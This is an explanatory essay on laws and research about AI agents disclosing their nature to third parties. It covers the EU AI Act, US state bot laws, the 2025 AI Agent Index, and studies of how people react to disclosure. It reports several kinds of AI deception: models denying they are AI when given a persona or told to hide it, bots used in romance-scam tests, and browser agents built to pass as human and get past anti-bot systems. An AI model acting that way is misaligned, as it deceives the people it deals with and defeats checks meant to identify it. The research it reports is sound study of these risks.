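# Should AI agents have to disclose themselves to the third parties they affect?

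## AI agents, the people they affect, and what a label can say

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf with some independence. Some agents are software that makes phone calls and writes messages, while others are physical machines, such as self-driving cars and delivery robots. Many of the people these agents affect, such as pedestrians crossing in front of a self-driving car, never chose to use one. Disclosure means telling those people something about the agent, such as that it is an AI, what it is about to do, or who sent it.

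*AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) describes a phone call answered by Dave Strauss, co-owner of the French restaurant Bouchon Racine. The voice sounded human but slightly off, and Strauss asked whether he was talking to a bot. It replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." He told it never to call again. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) describes other British restaurants struggling with automated requests around the time that Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in Britain.

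An AI agent is harder to recognize in an email than by its voice. Suppose an agent working for a software seller emails the owner of a bakery, proposes a meeting and answers her questions. Its emails may contain nothing that shows an AI wrote them. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest putting an AI label at the top of the message in this case.

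A driverless car may affect people without exchanging any words with them. When one approaches a crossing, a woman waiting there with a pushchair has to judge whether it will stop, with no driver's face to read. She may not even know that the car is driving itself. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh (2015) pointed out that big rotating sensors on the roof used to make such cars easy to recognise, and that smaller equipment would make them hard to tell from any other car.

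### Who is who

An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to use, and its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Often one party is both, as when a diner sends Muse to find a table. But when a recruitment agency runs an agent that writes to candidates for a client, the agency is the deployer and the client is the principal. A third party is someone the agent affects who is not its maker, deployer or user. Strauss, the baker and the woman at the kerb are third parties.

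The European Union's AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly. The European Commission explains that a person who uses an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act. The diner is therefore not a deployer, and the Act requires the company that provides the agent to make it disclose itself.

Third parties also differ in whether they can opt out. A counterparty can refuse to deal with the agent. Strauss can hang up, the baker can delete the email, and the booking platform Resy, according to Faisal, has banned bots outright. A bystander like the woman at the crossing has no dealings with the agent to refuse. She can wait or use another crossing, but she can't keep the car off the road.

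The distinction between counterparties and bystanders is not always clear. Strauss had already spent time on the call before he knew that he might want to end it, and a diner who finds that someone's bot has taken the last table is a bystander to the bot's conversation with the restaurant. Still, a label's usefulness depends largely on this distinction. A counterparty who learns that the caller is an AI can take her business elsewhere, while a bystander needs something she can use in the situation she is already in.

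### From the red flag to the "Turing Red Flag"

The British Parliament faced a similar problem in the 1860s, when steam traction engines began to share the roads with horses. The *Locomotive Act 1861* required owners to display the engine's weight and their own name on it, conspicuously and legibly. Owners could be fined up to five pounds for leaving these off and up to ten for fraudulently showing the wrong weight. Tolls rose with weight, so the figure probably mattered more to toll collectors than to passers-by.

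The Locomotives Act 1865, nicknamed the Red Flag Act, went further. Its rules, reprinted in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*, required a crew of at least three. One of them had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag, warn people riding or driving horses, and signal to the driver when to stop. Owners had to display their address as well as their name. The speed limit was four miles an hour, and two in towns.

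A rider who saw the flag learned only that an engine was coming. The man carrying it also had to help horses and carriages past, and the engine had to stop at his signal. Much of the protection came from those duties, which required the owner to pay wages and run the engine more slowly.

Walsh thought the Act had restricted vehicles more than safety required, which benefited the railways, but he liked the sentiment behind it, that the public had a right to be warned in advance until society had adjusted to a new technology. He dates the end of the flag requirement to 1896, but in England Parliament dropped it in 1878 and still required only that a person walk at least twenty yards ahead. The 1896 Act (text in vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*) then freed most vehicles under three tons from the older restrictions altogether.

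Walsh's proposal, circulated in 2015 and published in final form in 2016, applies the idea to AI. He called it the Turing Red Flag law, after Alan Turing, whose test is whether a machine can pass for a person. Under it, an autonomous system should be hard to mistake for anything else and "should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent", whether that agent is a person or another AI. Walsh argued that someone who sends a bot to bargain for a car would want the bot to be told whether it was facing a dealer or the dealer's bot. He offered the wording as a summary of intent and left the drafting to lawyers and technologists.

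For cars, Walsh suggested distinctive plates, like those for learner drivers, or a magenta light that flashes while the car is driving itself. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) adds the possibility of separate lanes. For telephone calls, he imagined a notice that an AI bot was about to come on the line, with the option to press 1 for a real person. The phrase "at the start of any interaction" fits calls better than streets. An interaction between a car and a pedestrian has no clear starting moment, so a mark on a car has to be visible all the time.

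The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) connected the proposal with a practical case that soon followed, Google's automated calling system Duplex. Duplex imitated the small tics of human speech and gave people who took its bookings the impression that they were talking to a person.

Walsh's law would require machines to identify themselves as machines but, unlike the Victorian statutes, would not require the owner's name. Under some earlier principles for robots, quoted in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), a robot's "machine nature should be transparent" and it should also be clear which person is legally responsible for it. That paper proposed turning the second principle into a duty to register a legal custodian for every autonomous robot, much as owners register cars.

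### What a disclosure can contain

Together, these proposals cover most of what a third party might learn. The table lists six kinds of content, and the examples without a source are illustrations.

| Content | Example | What the person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | A label at the top of an agent's email, as the European Commission suggests | Decide whether and how to reply |
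| Whether the automation is on | Walsh's flashing magenta light | Stop looking for cues from whoever is in the driving seat |
| What it will do next | A light showing that a car is yielding | Time her step off the kerb |
| What risk it carries | A notice that a delivery robot cannot detect people behind it | Keep away from the back of it |
| Whom it acts for | "I am calling for Ms Okafor" | Check the booking with Ms Okafor |
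| Where to complain | A telephone number on the robot's side | Report a fault or claim for damage |

An identity label states only that the agent is an AI, or that a vehicle is driving itself. An intention signal shows what the agent is about to do. Engineers call the lights, text or symbols that a vehicle displays to people outside it an external human-machine interface, or eHMI. A principal disclosure gives the name and contact details of whoever is behind the agent. The European Commission already wants part of this. Its guidelines call for AI agents to disclose the person they act for, as well as their artificial nature.

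People who see an identity label infer from it how the agent will behave, and they can be wrong. Walsh argues that a driver behind an autonomous car in fog need not leave a larger gap, because the car's radar can detect whether the road ahead is clear. But the label only identifies the car as autonomous, so she has to infer how its radar and brakes will perform. If the car does brake suddenly, she is closer to it than she would have been without the label.

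An intention signal leaves less to guesswork than a label does. Walsh cites a June 2015 Reuters report that a self-driving Google car had cut off a self-driving Delphi car that was about to change lanes. He thought broadcasting location and intentions would help prevent such incidents. Plates marking both cars as autonomous would not have shown where either was going.

On the telephone, too, knowing what an AI caller can do may be more useful than knowing that it is an AI. 紫牛新闻's *AI替人打电话订座成为现实，到底靠不靠谱？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper test of AI calling services, includes a call to a popular restaurant in Nanjing. The agent did not identify itself. It asked whether diners took a number or queued. The employee asked how many were coming and offered to keep a table, but the agent repeated its question. The employee might have coped better knowing what the caller could and could not handle. GeekRadar's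 *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) describes a similar limit in Duplex, which Google has since put inside its Gemini assistant. Duplex can accept a different time if the user's instructions allow it, but it cannot give a card number or pay over the phone. It would help a restaurant that wants a deposit to know this at the start of the call.

A principal disclosure is useful only to the extent that someone can act on it. UK Parliament's *HC Deb 31 October 1906 vol 163 cc1103-4* (1906) records an MP named Markham asking why the police did not prosecute the owners of traction engines that caused a nuisance under the 1861 Act. The Home Secretary replied that the section merely preserved the right of aggrieved people and local authorities to bring proceedings. Markham asked whether he expected a man to get out of bed at night to do that, and the Home Secretary answered that aggrieved persons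 had to prove the offence "on the spot". The owner's name on the engine therefore helped householders only if they were awake, close enough to read it and willing to go to court.

### Disclosure, warning, consent and waiver

People often confuse these four, and the differences have legal consequences. One booking call can contain all of them. "This is an AI assistant calling for Ms Okafor" is a disclosure, a statement of fact that requires nothing of the listener. "It sometimes mishears numbers, so please repeat the booking back" is a warning, which describes a danger and, as a good warning should, explains what to do about it. A label that only identifies the caller as an AI doesn't describe any particular danger, although a listener may well take it as a warning.

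Consent and waiver have to come from the person affected. If the agent asks whether the restaurant is happy to go on and the manager says yes, she has consented to dealing with an AI. Merely staying on the line is much weaker evidence of consent, and it is hardly evidence at all when a person has no way to refuse. Walsh's "press 1" makes consent possible because it offers the listener an alternative. A waiver goes further than consent because it gives up a legal claim in advance. The manager might agree, for example, that she will have no claim against anyone if the party fails to appear. Consent to a conversation does not include that. The woman at the crossing has not accepted any terms, though a passenger in the driverless taxi may have done so in an app.

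### Three things a disclosure can do

A disclosure can inform the person who receives it, change how she acts, and shift responsibility to her, so that she bears more of the loss if something goes wrong. 紫牛新闻 reports a call in which a disclosure did the first two. One user's calling app introduced itself as an AI assistant, and the restaurant hung up on hearing "AI". The user guessed that the staff had mistaken it for a sales call or a fraud, in which case the restaurant lost a customer because of the label.

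A label can also have one of the three effects without the others. Suppose the operator of the car at the crossing has fitted Walsh's magenta light. The woman with the pushchair knows what the light means, so she learns that the car is driving itself. She still waits for it to stop before crossing, as she would for any car, and if it hits her she has the same claim as before. A tourist who has never seen such a light steps back because a flashing lamp looks like trouble. He understands no more about the car than he did, and may take it for some sort of ambulance. A blind man cannot see the light and walks as he always does. The car hits him, and he accepts a lower settlement because the operator's insurer cites the light.

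*Powell v Fall*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1880, gives one early answer to whether the law would back that insurer. Sparks from a traction engine had set fire to a haystack. Casebriefs' *Powell v. Fall* records that the engine's construction conformed to the Acts of 1861 and 1865, that it was within the speed limit and that its crew had not been negligent. The court still held the owner liable because it found no exemption in the statutes. Complying with the red-flag legislation did not shift any of the loss onto the farmer. But a haystack cannot read a warning or get out of the way. A rider who saw the flag and came on anyway would have had a harder case, because the owner could have argued assumption of risk, a defence that bars or reduces a claim when the injured person knowingly and voluntarily accepted the danger.

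## What bot-disclosure laws require, and whom they protect

A company that obeys a modern bot-disclosure law by telling people they are dealing with an AI usually still has all its other duties, as the engine owner did in *Powell v Fall*. The laws differ mainly in whom the company has to tell. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, protects anyone who deals directly with an AI system, including a restaurateur who answers a call from a diner's bot. American state laws mostly protect the customers of a business that runs a bot, and the restaurateur on that call is not a customer.

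### The European duty to inform

Article 50(1) puts the duty on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people who interact with it learn that it is an AI. The duty also applies to providers outside the EU that sell there, and to those that give their software away under an open-source licence. A business that builds a chatbot for its own use is also a provider, but one that buys a finished booking agent and only switches it on is a deployer and has no duty under Article 50(1).

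The guidelines that explain the Article are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) settled the guidelines' text only on 20 July, less than two weeks before the Article began to apply in August. It postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready, but this did not delay the Article. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

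In the guidelines, the European Commission sets four conditions for coverage:

- The system must be an AI system. Ordinary out-of-office emails and quick replies that follow fixed rules fall outside.
- The provider must intend it to interact, which means that information or actions pass both ways and the system responds to what the person does. A spam filter does not interact in this sense, and nor does a door that opens by facial recognition.
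- The interaction must be direct. If a helpdesk employee reads an AI's suggestions and then writes to the customer herself, the customer is dealing with the employee.
- The other party must be a natural person, meaning a human being. Agents that exchange data only with other machines fall outside.

A provider must still disclose the AI even if a human could check its messages. A service that mixes human and AI replies must label the AI replies, unless people have properly reviewed and sent them. The guidelines do not define a proper review, but a salesperson who approves four hundred emails in a morning has probably not carried one out.

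An interaction can be physical, the machine can start it, and one message with one reply is enough. The Commission's examples include humanoid robots and robotic pets but not self-driving cars. Read literally, the definition might cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb and a self-driving car that brakes for her, since each has responded to the other's action. A court may never have to decide this, because Article 2(2) of the Act leaves high-risk AI in road vehicles almost entirely to the EU's separate legislation on vehicle approval, so Article 50(1) does little for pedestrians.

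### Agents that meet people nobody foresaw

The provider of an AI personal assistant cannot know in advance which phone calls, emails and web forms will reach a person. If the provider cannot reliably tell before release whether the agent will interact with people directly, the European Commission asks it to build and instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever a person is reasonably likely to be on the other end. The duty also applies when that person is acting for a company, such as a restaurant manager taking a booking, and when the last agent in a chain talks to a person.

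Under the guidelines, agents should name the person they act for. They should also identify themselves to their own users at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation or rely on another AI's output.

The AI Act entitles each new person to a notice no later than their first interaction with an agent. If an agent speaks to a waiter on Monday and the manager on Tuesday, both must be notified. The bot that called Dave Strauss seems to have identified itself only when he asked. His restaurant is in Britain, where the Act does not apply, but a restaurateur in Lyon who got the same call could complain that the notice came too late.

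One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice, long conversations with an AI companion, and conversations with children. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

Providers can choose the form of the notice, within limits. The guidelines reject several common forms if the provider relies on them alone:

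- a statement in the terms and conditions, in technical documentation or in a web address;
- a watermark or other mark that only software can read;
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like picture that may mislead;
- a general line such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots);
- a distinctive tone at the start of a call.

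Saying "This is an AI-powered assistant" at the start of a call would tell the caller that she is speaking to a machine, which she would not learn from a chime or from a disclosure on page nine of terms she hasn't read.

### When the answer is obvious

A provider need not give notice where the AI's nature is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a phrase from EU consumer law. The provider has to show that this exception applies. It first works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market, and then considers what an average member of that group would notice. If the group includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must expect less knowledge and attention from them.

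The European Commission confines the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It does not accept the argument that everybody now knows chatbots exist. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, while a helpdesk chatbot open to the public does not. With physical machines, visible mechanical parts count towards obviousness and a lifelike imitation counts against it. A robotic pet that closely resembles the animal therefore needs a notice, but a six-wheeled delivery robot with a lid and no face probably doesn't.

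This exemption for the robot is sensible because a passer-by can see that it is a machine. But she may well want to know whether it will stop for her, or whom to call when it blocks a wheelchair ramp, and Article 50(1) does not entitle her to that information.

A second exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. An undercover AI agent need not disclose itself, since that would defeat its purpose, but a police chatbot that the public can use to report crimes still must.

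### Fines, and what a label does not excuse

Providers that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the Act, but Article 50 gives the complainant no compensation. A baker who spends an afternoon corresponding with an unlabelled sales agent may get the company fined, but she would receive nothing under the article for her lost time.

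Complying with Article 50 gives a provider little legal protection. The European Commission cites a recital of the Act under which compliance does not show that the use of a system is lawful. Consumer and data-protection law still apply in full. If a trader's bot misdescribes a holiday flat, the trader has still misdescribed it, even if the bot was properly labelled. Article 50 contains no rule about who bears a loss after a disclosure, so ordinary liability law applies.

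### People whom the system never addresses

The duty applies only when an AI system interacts directly with people, so a system can affect people without anyone having to tell them. The European Commission says Article 50(1) does not cover recommender systems, back-end tools that support decisions, or software that transcribes customers' calls for behavioural analysis. With the call software, a customer may speak only to people and never learn that an AI analysed how she spoke.

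The same difficulty arises when agents deal with each other. Suppose a landlord's agent and a letting platform's agent agree on the rent for a flat, and an employee tells the tenant the figure. The agents have exchanged only data, the employee is human, and the tenant hears nothing about either agent. A diner who loses a restaurant's last table to someone's bot is in a similar position.

Article 26(11) of the Act fills part of this gap. It requires deployers of high-risk AI systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to such a system. The high-risk list includes systems that sort job applications and assess creditworthiness. Placing the duty on deployers makes sense because an employer knows who has applied and the software company does not. The European Commission treats this duty and Article 50's as complementary and allows a single notice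 to satisfy both. Article 26(11) follows the Act's timetable for high-risk systems, which is separate from Article 50's.

The notice about a decision may be the more useful of the two for the person affected. A rejected applicant who learns from it that an AI assessed her can, in many cases, use Article 86 of the Act to demand an explanation of the AI's role. However, the high-risk list covers only certain fields, which do not include restaurant bookings.

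Colorado's legislature passed a similar pair of requirements in its 2024 AI Act, but postponed the Act before it took effect. As passed, the Act required businesses to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person. It also required notice before a high-risk system helped decide matters such as a job or a loan, and entitled people to learn the reasons for an unfavourable decision, correct wrong data and appeal.

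### The American state laws

California's bot law, SB 1001, took effect in 2019 and is much narrower than Article 50(1), partly because of free-speech objections to earlier drafts. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to interact online with someone in California with intent to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the bot's user is also trying to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or purchase or to influence a vote.

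A bot that poses as a delighted customer to sell a worthless supplement fits that description, but one that poses as a human sales assistant and describes the supplement accurately may not, because it deceives people only about who is speaking. An ordinary telephone call probably falls outside California's law as well, since the law's definition of "online" covers websites and apps. The law applies to whoever uses the bot, and "person" includes companies and government agencies, according to a California State Assembly committee paper. Private individuals can also break the law, although they have no duty under Article 50(1) when they send an agent on a personal errand.

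Under SB 1001, a person using a bot "shall not be liable under this section" if he discloses that it is one. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform. This protects the user only from liability under the bot law, and the next section of the code adds that law's duties to those in other laws. A dealer whose labelled bot misstates a car's mileage has complied with SB 1001 but can still face a claim for fraud.

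California's AB 410 would have gone much further by requiring bots to disclose themselves before interacting with anyone, answer truthfully when asked about their identity, and not pass themselves off as human (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 410*, 2025). A committee held the bill under submission on 29 August 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 410*, 2025), which is a common way to shelve a bill in California.

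Utah passed its law in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. A business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the consumer makes a clear and unambiguous request. People in licensed occupations must give notice at the start, without being asked, when a client deals with an AI in a high-risk interaction. Broadly, a high-risk interaction is one that collects sensitive information and gives personal advice on matters such as health, money or law.

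In Utah, a business avoids penalties for non-disclosure if its AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. But a business accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. If a shop's labelled chatbot deceptively promises a refund that the shop does not give, the label protects the shop from a penalty for hiding the bot, but the shop cannot blame the bot for the deception.

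The second provision blocks one way a business might use an AI to avoid responsibility, but it applies only to the laws that Utah's consumer-protection agency enforces. It does not determine what happens when a delivery robot knocks someone down and its operator argues that the person had seen the label.

Maine's 2025 law requires a business to notify consumers clearly and conspicuously when it uses a chatbot or similar technology in trade with them in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking she is dealing with a human being. The law applies whether or not the business intends to deceive. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice, and a consumer who has lost money through one can sue under Maine's general law on such practices. A business that gives the required notice avoids this violation, but the law does not state that notice affects any other claim.

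New York and California also passed laws in 2025 for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users generally know from the start that they are talking to software, so the legislators worried that they would forget it. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours during an ongoing conversation. California requires reminders at the same interval for users the operator knows are minors. It also requires a warning that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors, which gives parents information that an AI label alone would not.

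Both states require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, in addition to disclosing that the chatbot is a machine. California also lets an injured user sue for damages, and its law expressly leaves the operator's other legal duties in place.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the person learns | When | Penalty | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with an AI system, unless its nature is obvious | That it is an AI | At the first interaction at the latest | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Anyone who deals directly with the system |
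| California bot law (2019) | Deceptive use of an online bot to promote a sale or sway a vote | That it is a bot | No set moment | None in the bot law itself; up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair-competition law | People in California whom the bot targets as buyers, sellers or voters |
| Utah (as amended in 2025) | A consumer's clear question, or high-risk advice in a licensed occupation | That it is generative AI and not a human | On request; at the start for high-risk advice | Up to $2,500 per violation | Consumers and clients |
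| Maine (2025) | A chatbot that could mislead a reasonable consumer | That she is not dealing with a human | No set moment | As for other unfair trade practices | Consumers |
| New York companion law (2025) | Use of an AI companion | That it is not human | At the start, then every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day | Users |
| California companion law (2025) | A chatbot that could mislead a reasonable person; any user known to be a minor | That it is an AI | No set moment; every three hours for minors | Damages to the user of at least $1,000 per violation | Users |

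Only the law in the first row would help a restaurateur who answers a call from a diner's bot. Utah's law puts the duty on businesses that sell to consumers, and the diner is not selling anything. Maine's applies only when the person misled is a consumer, which the restaurateur is not. California's covers online communication that deceives someone about its content, and the bot is making an honest request by phone. The American legislators had in mind businesses that use bots to deal with customers, and they have not updated the laws for personal agents, which deal with businesses on a customer's behalf.

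### What agents' developers document

The evidence so far on whether agents disclose themselves in practice comes from before August 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, using public information up to the end of 2025. These include chat assistants that can carry out tasks, agents that operate a web browser, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.

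The Index's heading for this finding is that most agents do not disclose themselves to users or third parties by default. The method does not support a claim that strong, because the researchers read documents and did not test how the agents behaved. Some of the 21 agents may disclose themselves even though their developers have not documented it. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the thirty sent substantive comments.

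The Index by Staufer and colleagues shows more firmly that business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent. Under Article 50(1), however, a platform that is the provider of the finished agent must design disclosure into it, and a contract clause telling customers to inform people would not be enough. A customer that builds something new and puts it into service under its own name may itself be the provider. A small firm that assembles an agent from templates may not realise that it could have taken on the provider's duty.

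The Index also found that seven of the thirty agents publish stable technical identifiers that websites can check. Six look like human visitors because they present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or local internet addresses. BrowserUse advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from.

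A signature of this kind helps a booking platform that wants to block bots, but a restaurant employee who reads a message the agent sent through a contact form cannot see the signature. Under the Commission's guidelines, a mark that only software can read does not satisfy Article 50(1).

### Whether models admit it when asked

Strauss got an honest answer when he asked whether he was talking to a bot. Several research groups have tested how often other people would get one by asking the same question of the language models that such agents run on.

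*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) asked six models in writing whether they were AI, using twenty versions of the question and 35 different sets of background instructions. It repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 exchanges per model. When told only to be a helpful assistant, most of the models acknowledged being an AI almost every time, although Hume's EVI did so much less often.

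Models disclosed that they were AI less often when given a persona. With an instruction such as "You are female called Jane who is 20 years old", most of them disclosed less than half the time. When the instruction added that Jane must not say she was an AI, every model's disclosure rate in writing fell below 1.5%. Even when the researchers put another instruction first, telling the model always to disclose when asked, it did so in fewer than a quarter of cases.

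*Disclosure By Design* used questions that its researchers wrote in English. *RealityTest* (2026), a larger study also from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected questions from 784 people in 49 countries and five languages. Each participant read or heard the end of a conversation and said what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. The researchers put the direct questions to 17 models in writing and six in speech. The models played roles such as a bank's customer-service agent, and their instructions did not mention disclosure.

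The models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of written cases and 10% to 57% of spoken ones. Models from the same company could differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time, and its later GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. In writing, the wording of the question accounted for more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). A caller may therefore get a true answer or a false denial from the same system, depending on how they phrase the question.

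*RealityTest* also found that a deployer can greatly reduce disclosure by adding one sentence to a model's instructions. With "Never say you are AI." added, disclosure rates for the best-performing models dropped to between 3% and 27%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed nearly 90% of the time with no role or instructions, but under 5% with the added sentence. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those in these studies and may resist such instructions better, but Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, so the weakness is not confined to early chatbots.

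People who suspect they are talking to a bot often do not ask outright. Only 31% of the responses in *RealityTest* were direct questions. In others, participants asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?") or requested something a machine might be unable to do, such as a video call. In 37% of responses, they did not explicitly probe the speaker's identity, though some of those participants had misunderstood the task. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a real match.

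This finding is a problem for a law like Utah's, whose ordinary disclosure duty applies only after a clear and unambiguous request. Most of the participants were trying to find out whether they were dealing with a bot and still would not have triggered that duty. A notice at the start reaches people who are too polite to ask and people who suspect nothing.

A related problem arises when the AI poses as an expert. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked sixteen openly available models about their knowledge and expertise, without asking directly whether they were AI. In neutral conditions, the models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of responses. When playing a professional, they did so in 36.2%. On the first question, models acknowledged being AI in 35.4% of responses when playing a financial adviser and 3.8% when playing a neurosurgeon.

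That study also found a partial remedy. Adding the line "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. Deployers can therefore increase disclosure substantially with one specific sentence, although a third of the responses still contained no acknowledgement.

Fraudsters do not want to disclose that they use AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied romance scams, in which a criminal builds a false relationship before asking for money. The researchers instructed three commercial models to keep up a human persona and put five challenges to each, twenty times apiece. One challenge told the model that deceiving people with AI was unethical and that it should admit what it was. None of the 300 replies contained an admission. Asking whether they are talking to an AI will not protect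 victims of such scams, who have more to lose than a restaurateur with an empty table.

These results matter in the EU because the European Commission holds the provider responsible for effective notice, whoever deploys the system. It also requires the system to answer truthfully when someone asks what it is. If one line from a customer can make an agent stop being honest about this, its provider has arguably not designed it to inform people. Courts may disagree, but a provider would be unwise to rely on the model alone. A company that supplies telephone agents could play a recorded notice before the model speaks and prevent its customers from turning the notice off.

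## What people do when told they are dealing with an AI

A recorded notice ensures that whoever answers the phone learns that the caller is an AI. To find out whether this changes how people act, researchers have to keep the agent the same and vary only what people learn about it. If they compare an AI caller with a human one instead, any difference may come from the AI's voice or mistakes rather than the disclosure. Two of the largest recent studies, on job interviews and debt collection, compared AI callers with human ones.

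Some people in these experiments left the interaction. Others stayed but offered the AI worse terms or trusted it less, and many changed nothing.

### Two experiments from 2019

Luo, Tong and colleagues (*Machines vs. Humans*, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The call offered an attractive loan renewal, according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, 2025). Some of the chatbots disclosed what they were at the start, some later and some never.

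The undisclosed bots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they were dealing with a bot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt, had shorter calls and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

The effect was weaker when disclosure came late, and also weaker among customers who had used AI before. Article 50(1) rules out late disclosure. Late disclosure also takes up customers' time before they can decide whether to spend it.

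Whether the early disclosure protected anyone depends on the loan. If the renewal was a good offer, most of the people who refused it lost something, and so did the company. But a customer who was already borrowing too much was better off hanging up, and both kinds of refusal look the same in the purchase rates.

Losses are easier to count in a game. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers had 698 people each play at least 50 rounds with the same partner, either a human or a bot. They told about half the players the truth about their partner and lied to the rest. Since some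 players believed their human partner was a bot, the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the partner.

Players cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed they were playing with a bot. Labeling a partner as a bot made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, regardless of the partner's earlier moves. Bots that passed as human drew more cooperation than real humans did. Disclosure removed that advantage, and the disclosed bots drew as much cooperation as human partners only late in the game, after cooperation between humans had declined.

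The bots adapted too, because their learning algorithm, S++, becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as its expected earnings fall. Those expected earnings fell further for disclosed bots because players defected against them more, so the players' suspicion may have made these bots less cooperative.

Players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so the label probably reduced earnings on both sides. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to prevent this by advising another 190 players that people do better when they treat the bot as a human, but the advice made practically no difference.

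### What 1,000 truck drivers would do

The best field evidence on disclosure by a voice agent comes from YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that finds loads for truck drivers. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to calls from different versions of the platform's bot. The calls date from 2022 or earlier. One version greeted the driver and offered a load. Another also introduced itself in the greeting as the company's AI customer service.

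About 85% of drivers responded to the undisclosed bot, and disclosure lowered that by 11.1 percentage points. For 1,000 drivers, the arithmetic is:

- without disclosure, 85% of 1,000 is 850 who respond;
- with disclosure, 73.9% of 1,000 is 739 who respond;
- the difference is 111 drivers.

Allowing for sampling error, the difference is between about 89 and 133. This is a net figure, so if the disclosure prompted a few drivers to respond who otherwise would not have, more than 111 behaved differently. Drivers heard the disclosure only after picking up, so these people answered the phone and then dropped out. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* (2023) reports that disclosure made drivers more likely to hang up.

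The platform, however, wanted drivers to take loads. Xu and colleagues report in their appendix that, without disclosure, about 354 drivers in 1,000 showed an intention to accept the load, compared with about 362 with disclosure. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from 24 fewer drivers per 1,000 to 40 more. The most likely explanation is that most of those who dropped out did not want the load anyway, so disclosure saved them a pointless conversation and the platform lost few willing drivers, if any.

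The effect was much milder than in the loan calls. A driver on a freight platform is looking for work and has a reason to listen to the bot, whereas a bank customer may not want a sales call. The disclosure was also weak, since the Chinese phrase literally means "intelligent customer service" and the bot called itself the dispatcher in its next turn. A plainer statement might have put off more drivers.

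Luo and colleagues' 79.7% is a share of the people who would have bought, so the base rate matters when comparing the two studies. If 100 customers in 1,000 would have bought from the undisclosed bot, disclosure changes the decision of about 80, but if only 20 would have bought, it changes the decision of about 16.

Xu and colleagues also tested bots that said "um", "uh" and "well". A bot that used both kinds of hesitation lost only 55 responses per 1,000 when it disclosed that it was a bot. It still got about as many responses as a bot that neither hesitated nor disclosed. YunYou has since adopted the human-sounding speech.

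A bot that identifies itself as AI but hesitates like a person gives businesses an easy way to be honest without losing calls. The benefit to drivers is less clear. They were 7.5 points more likely to disclose information to this bot than to the plain one. If the bot's disclosure made them more careful, its imitation of human speech more than offset that.

### Worse terms for the AI

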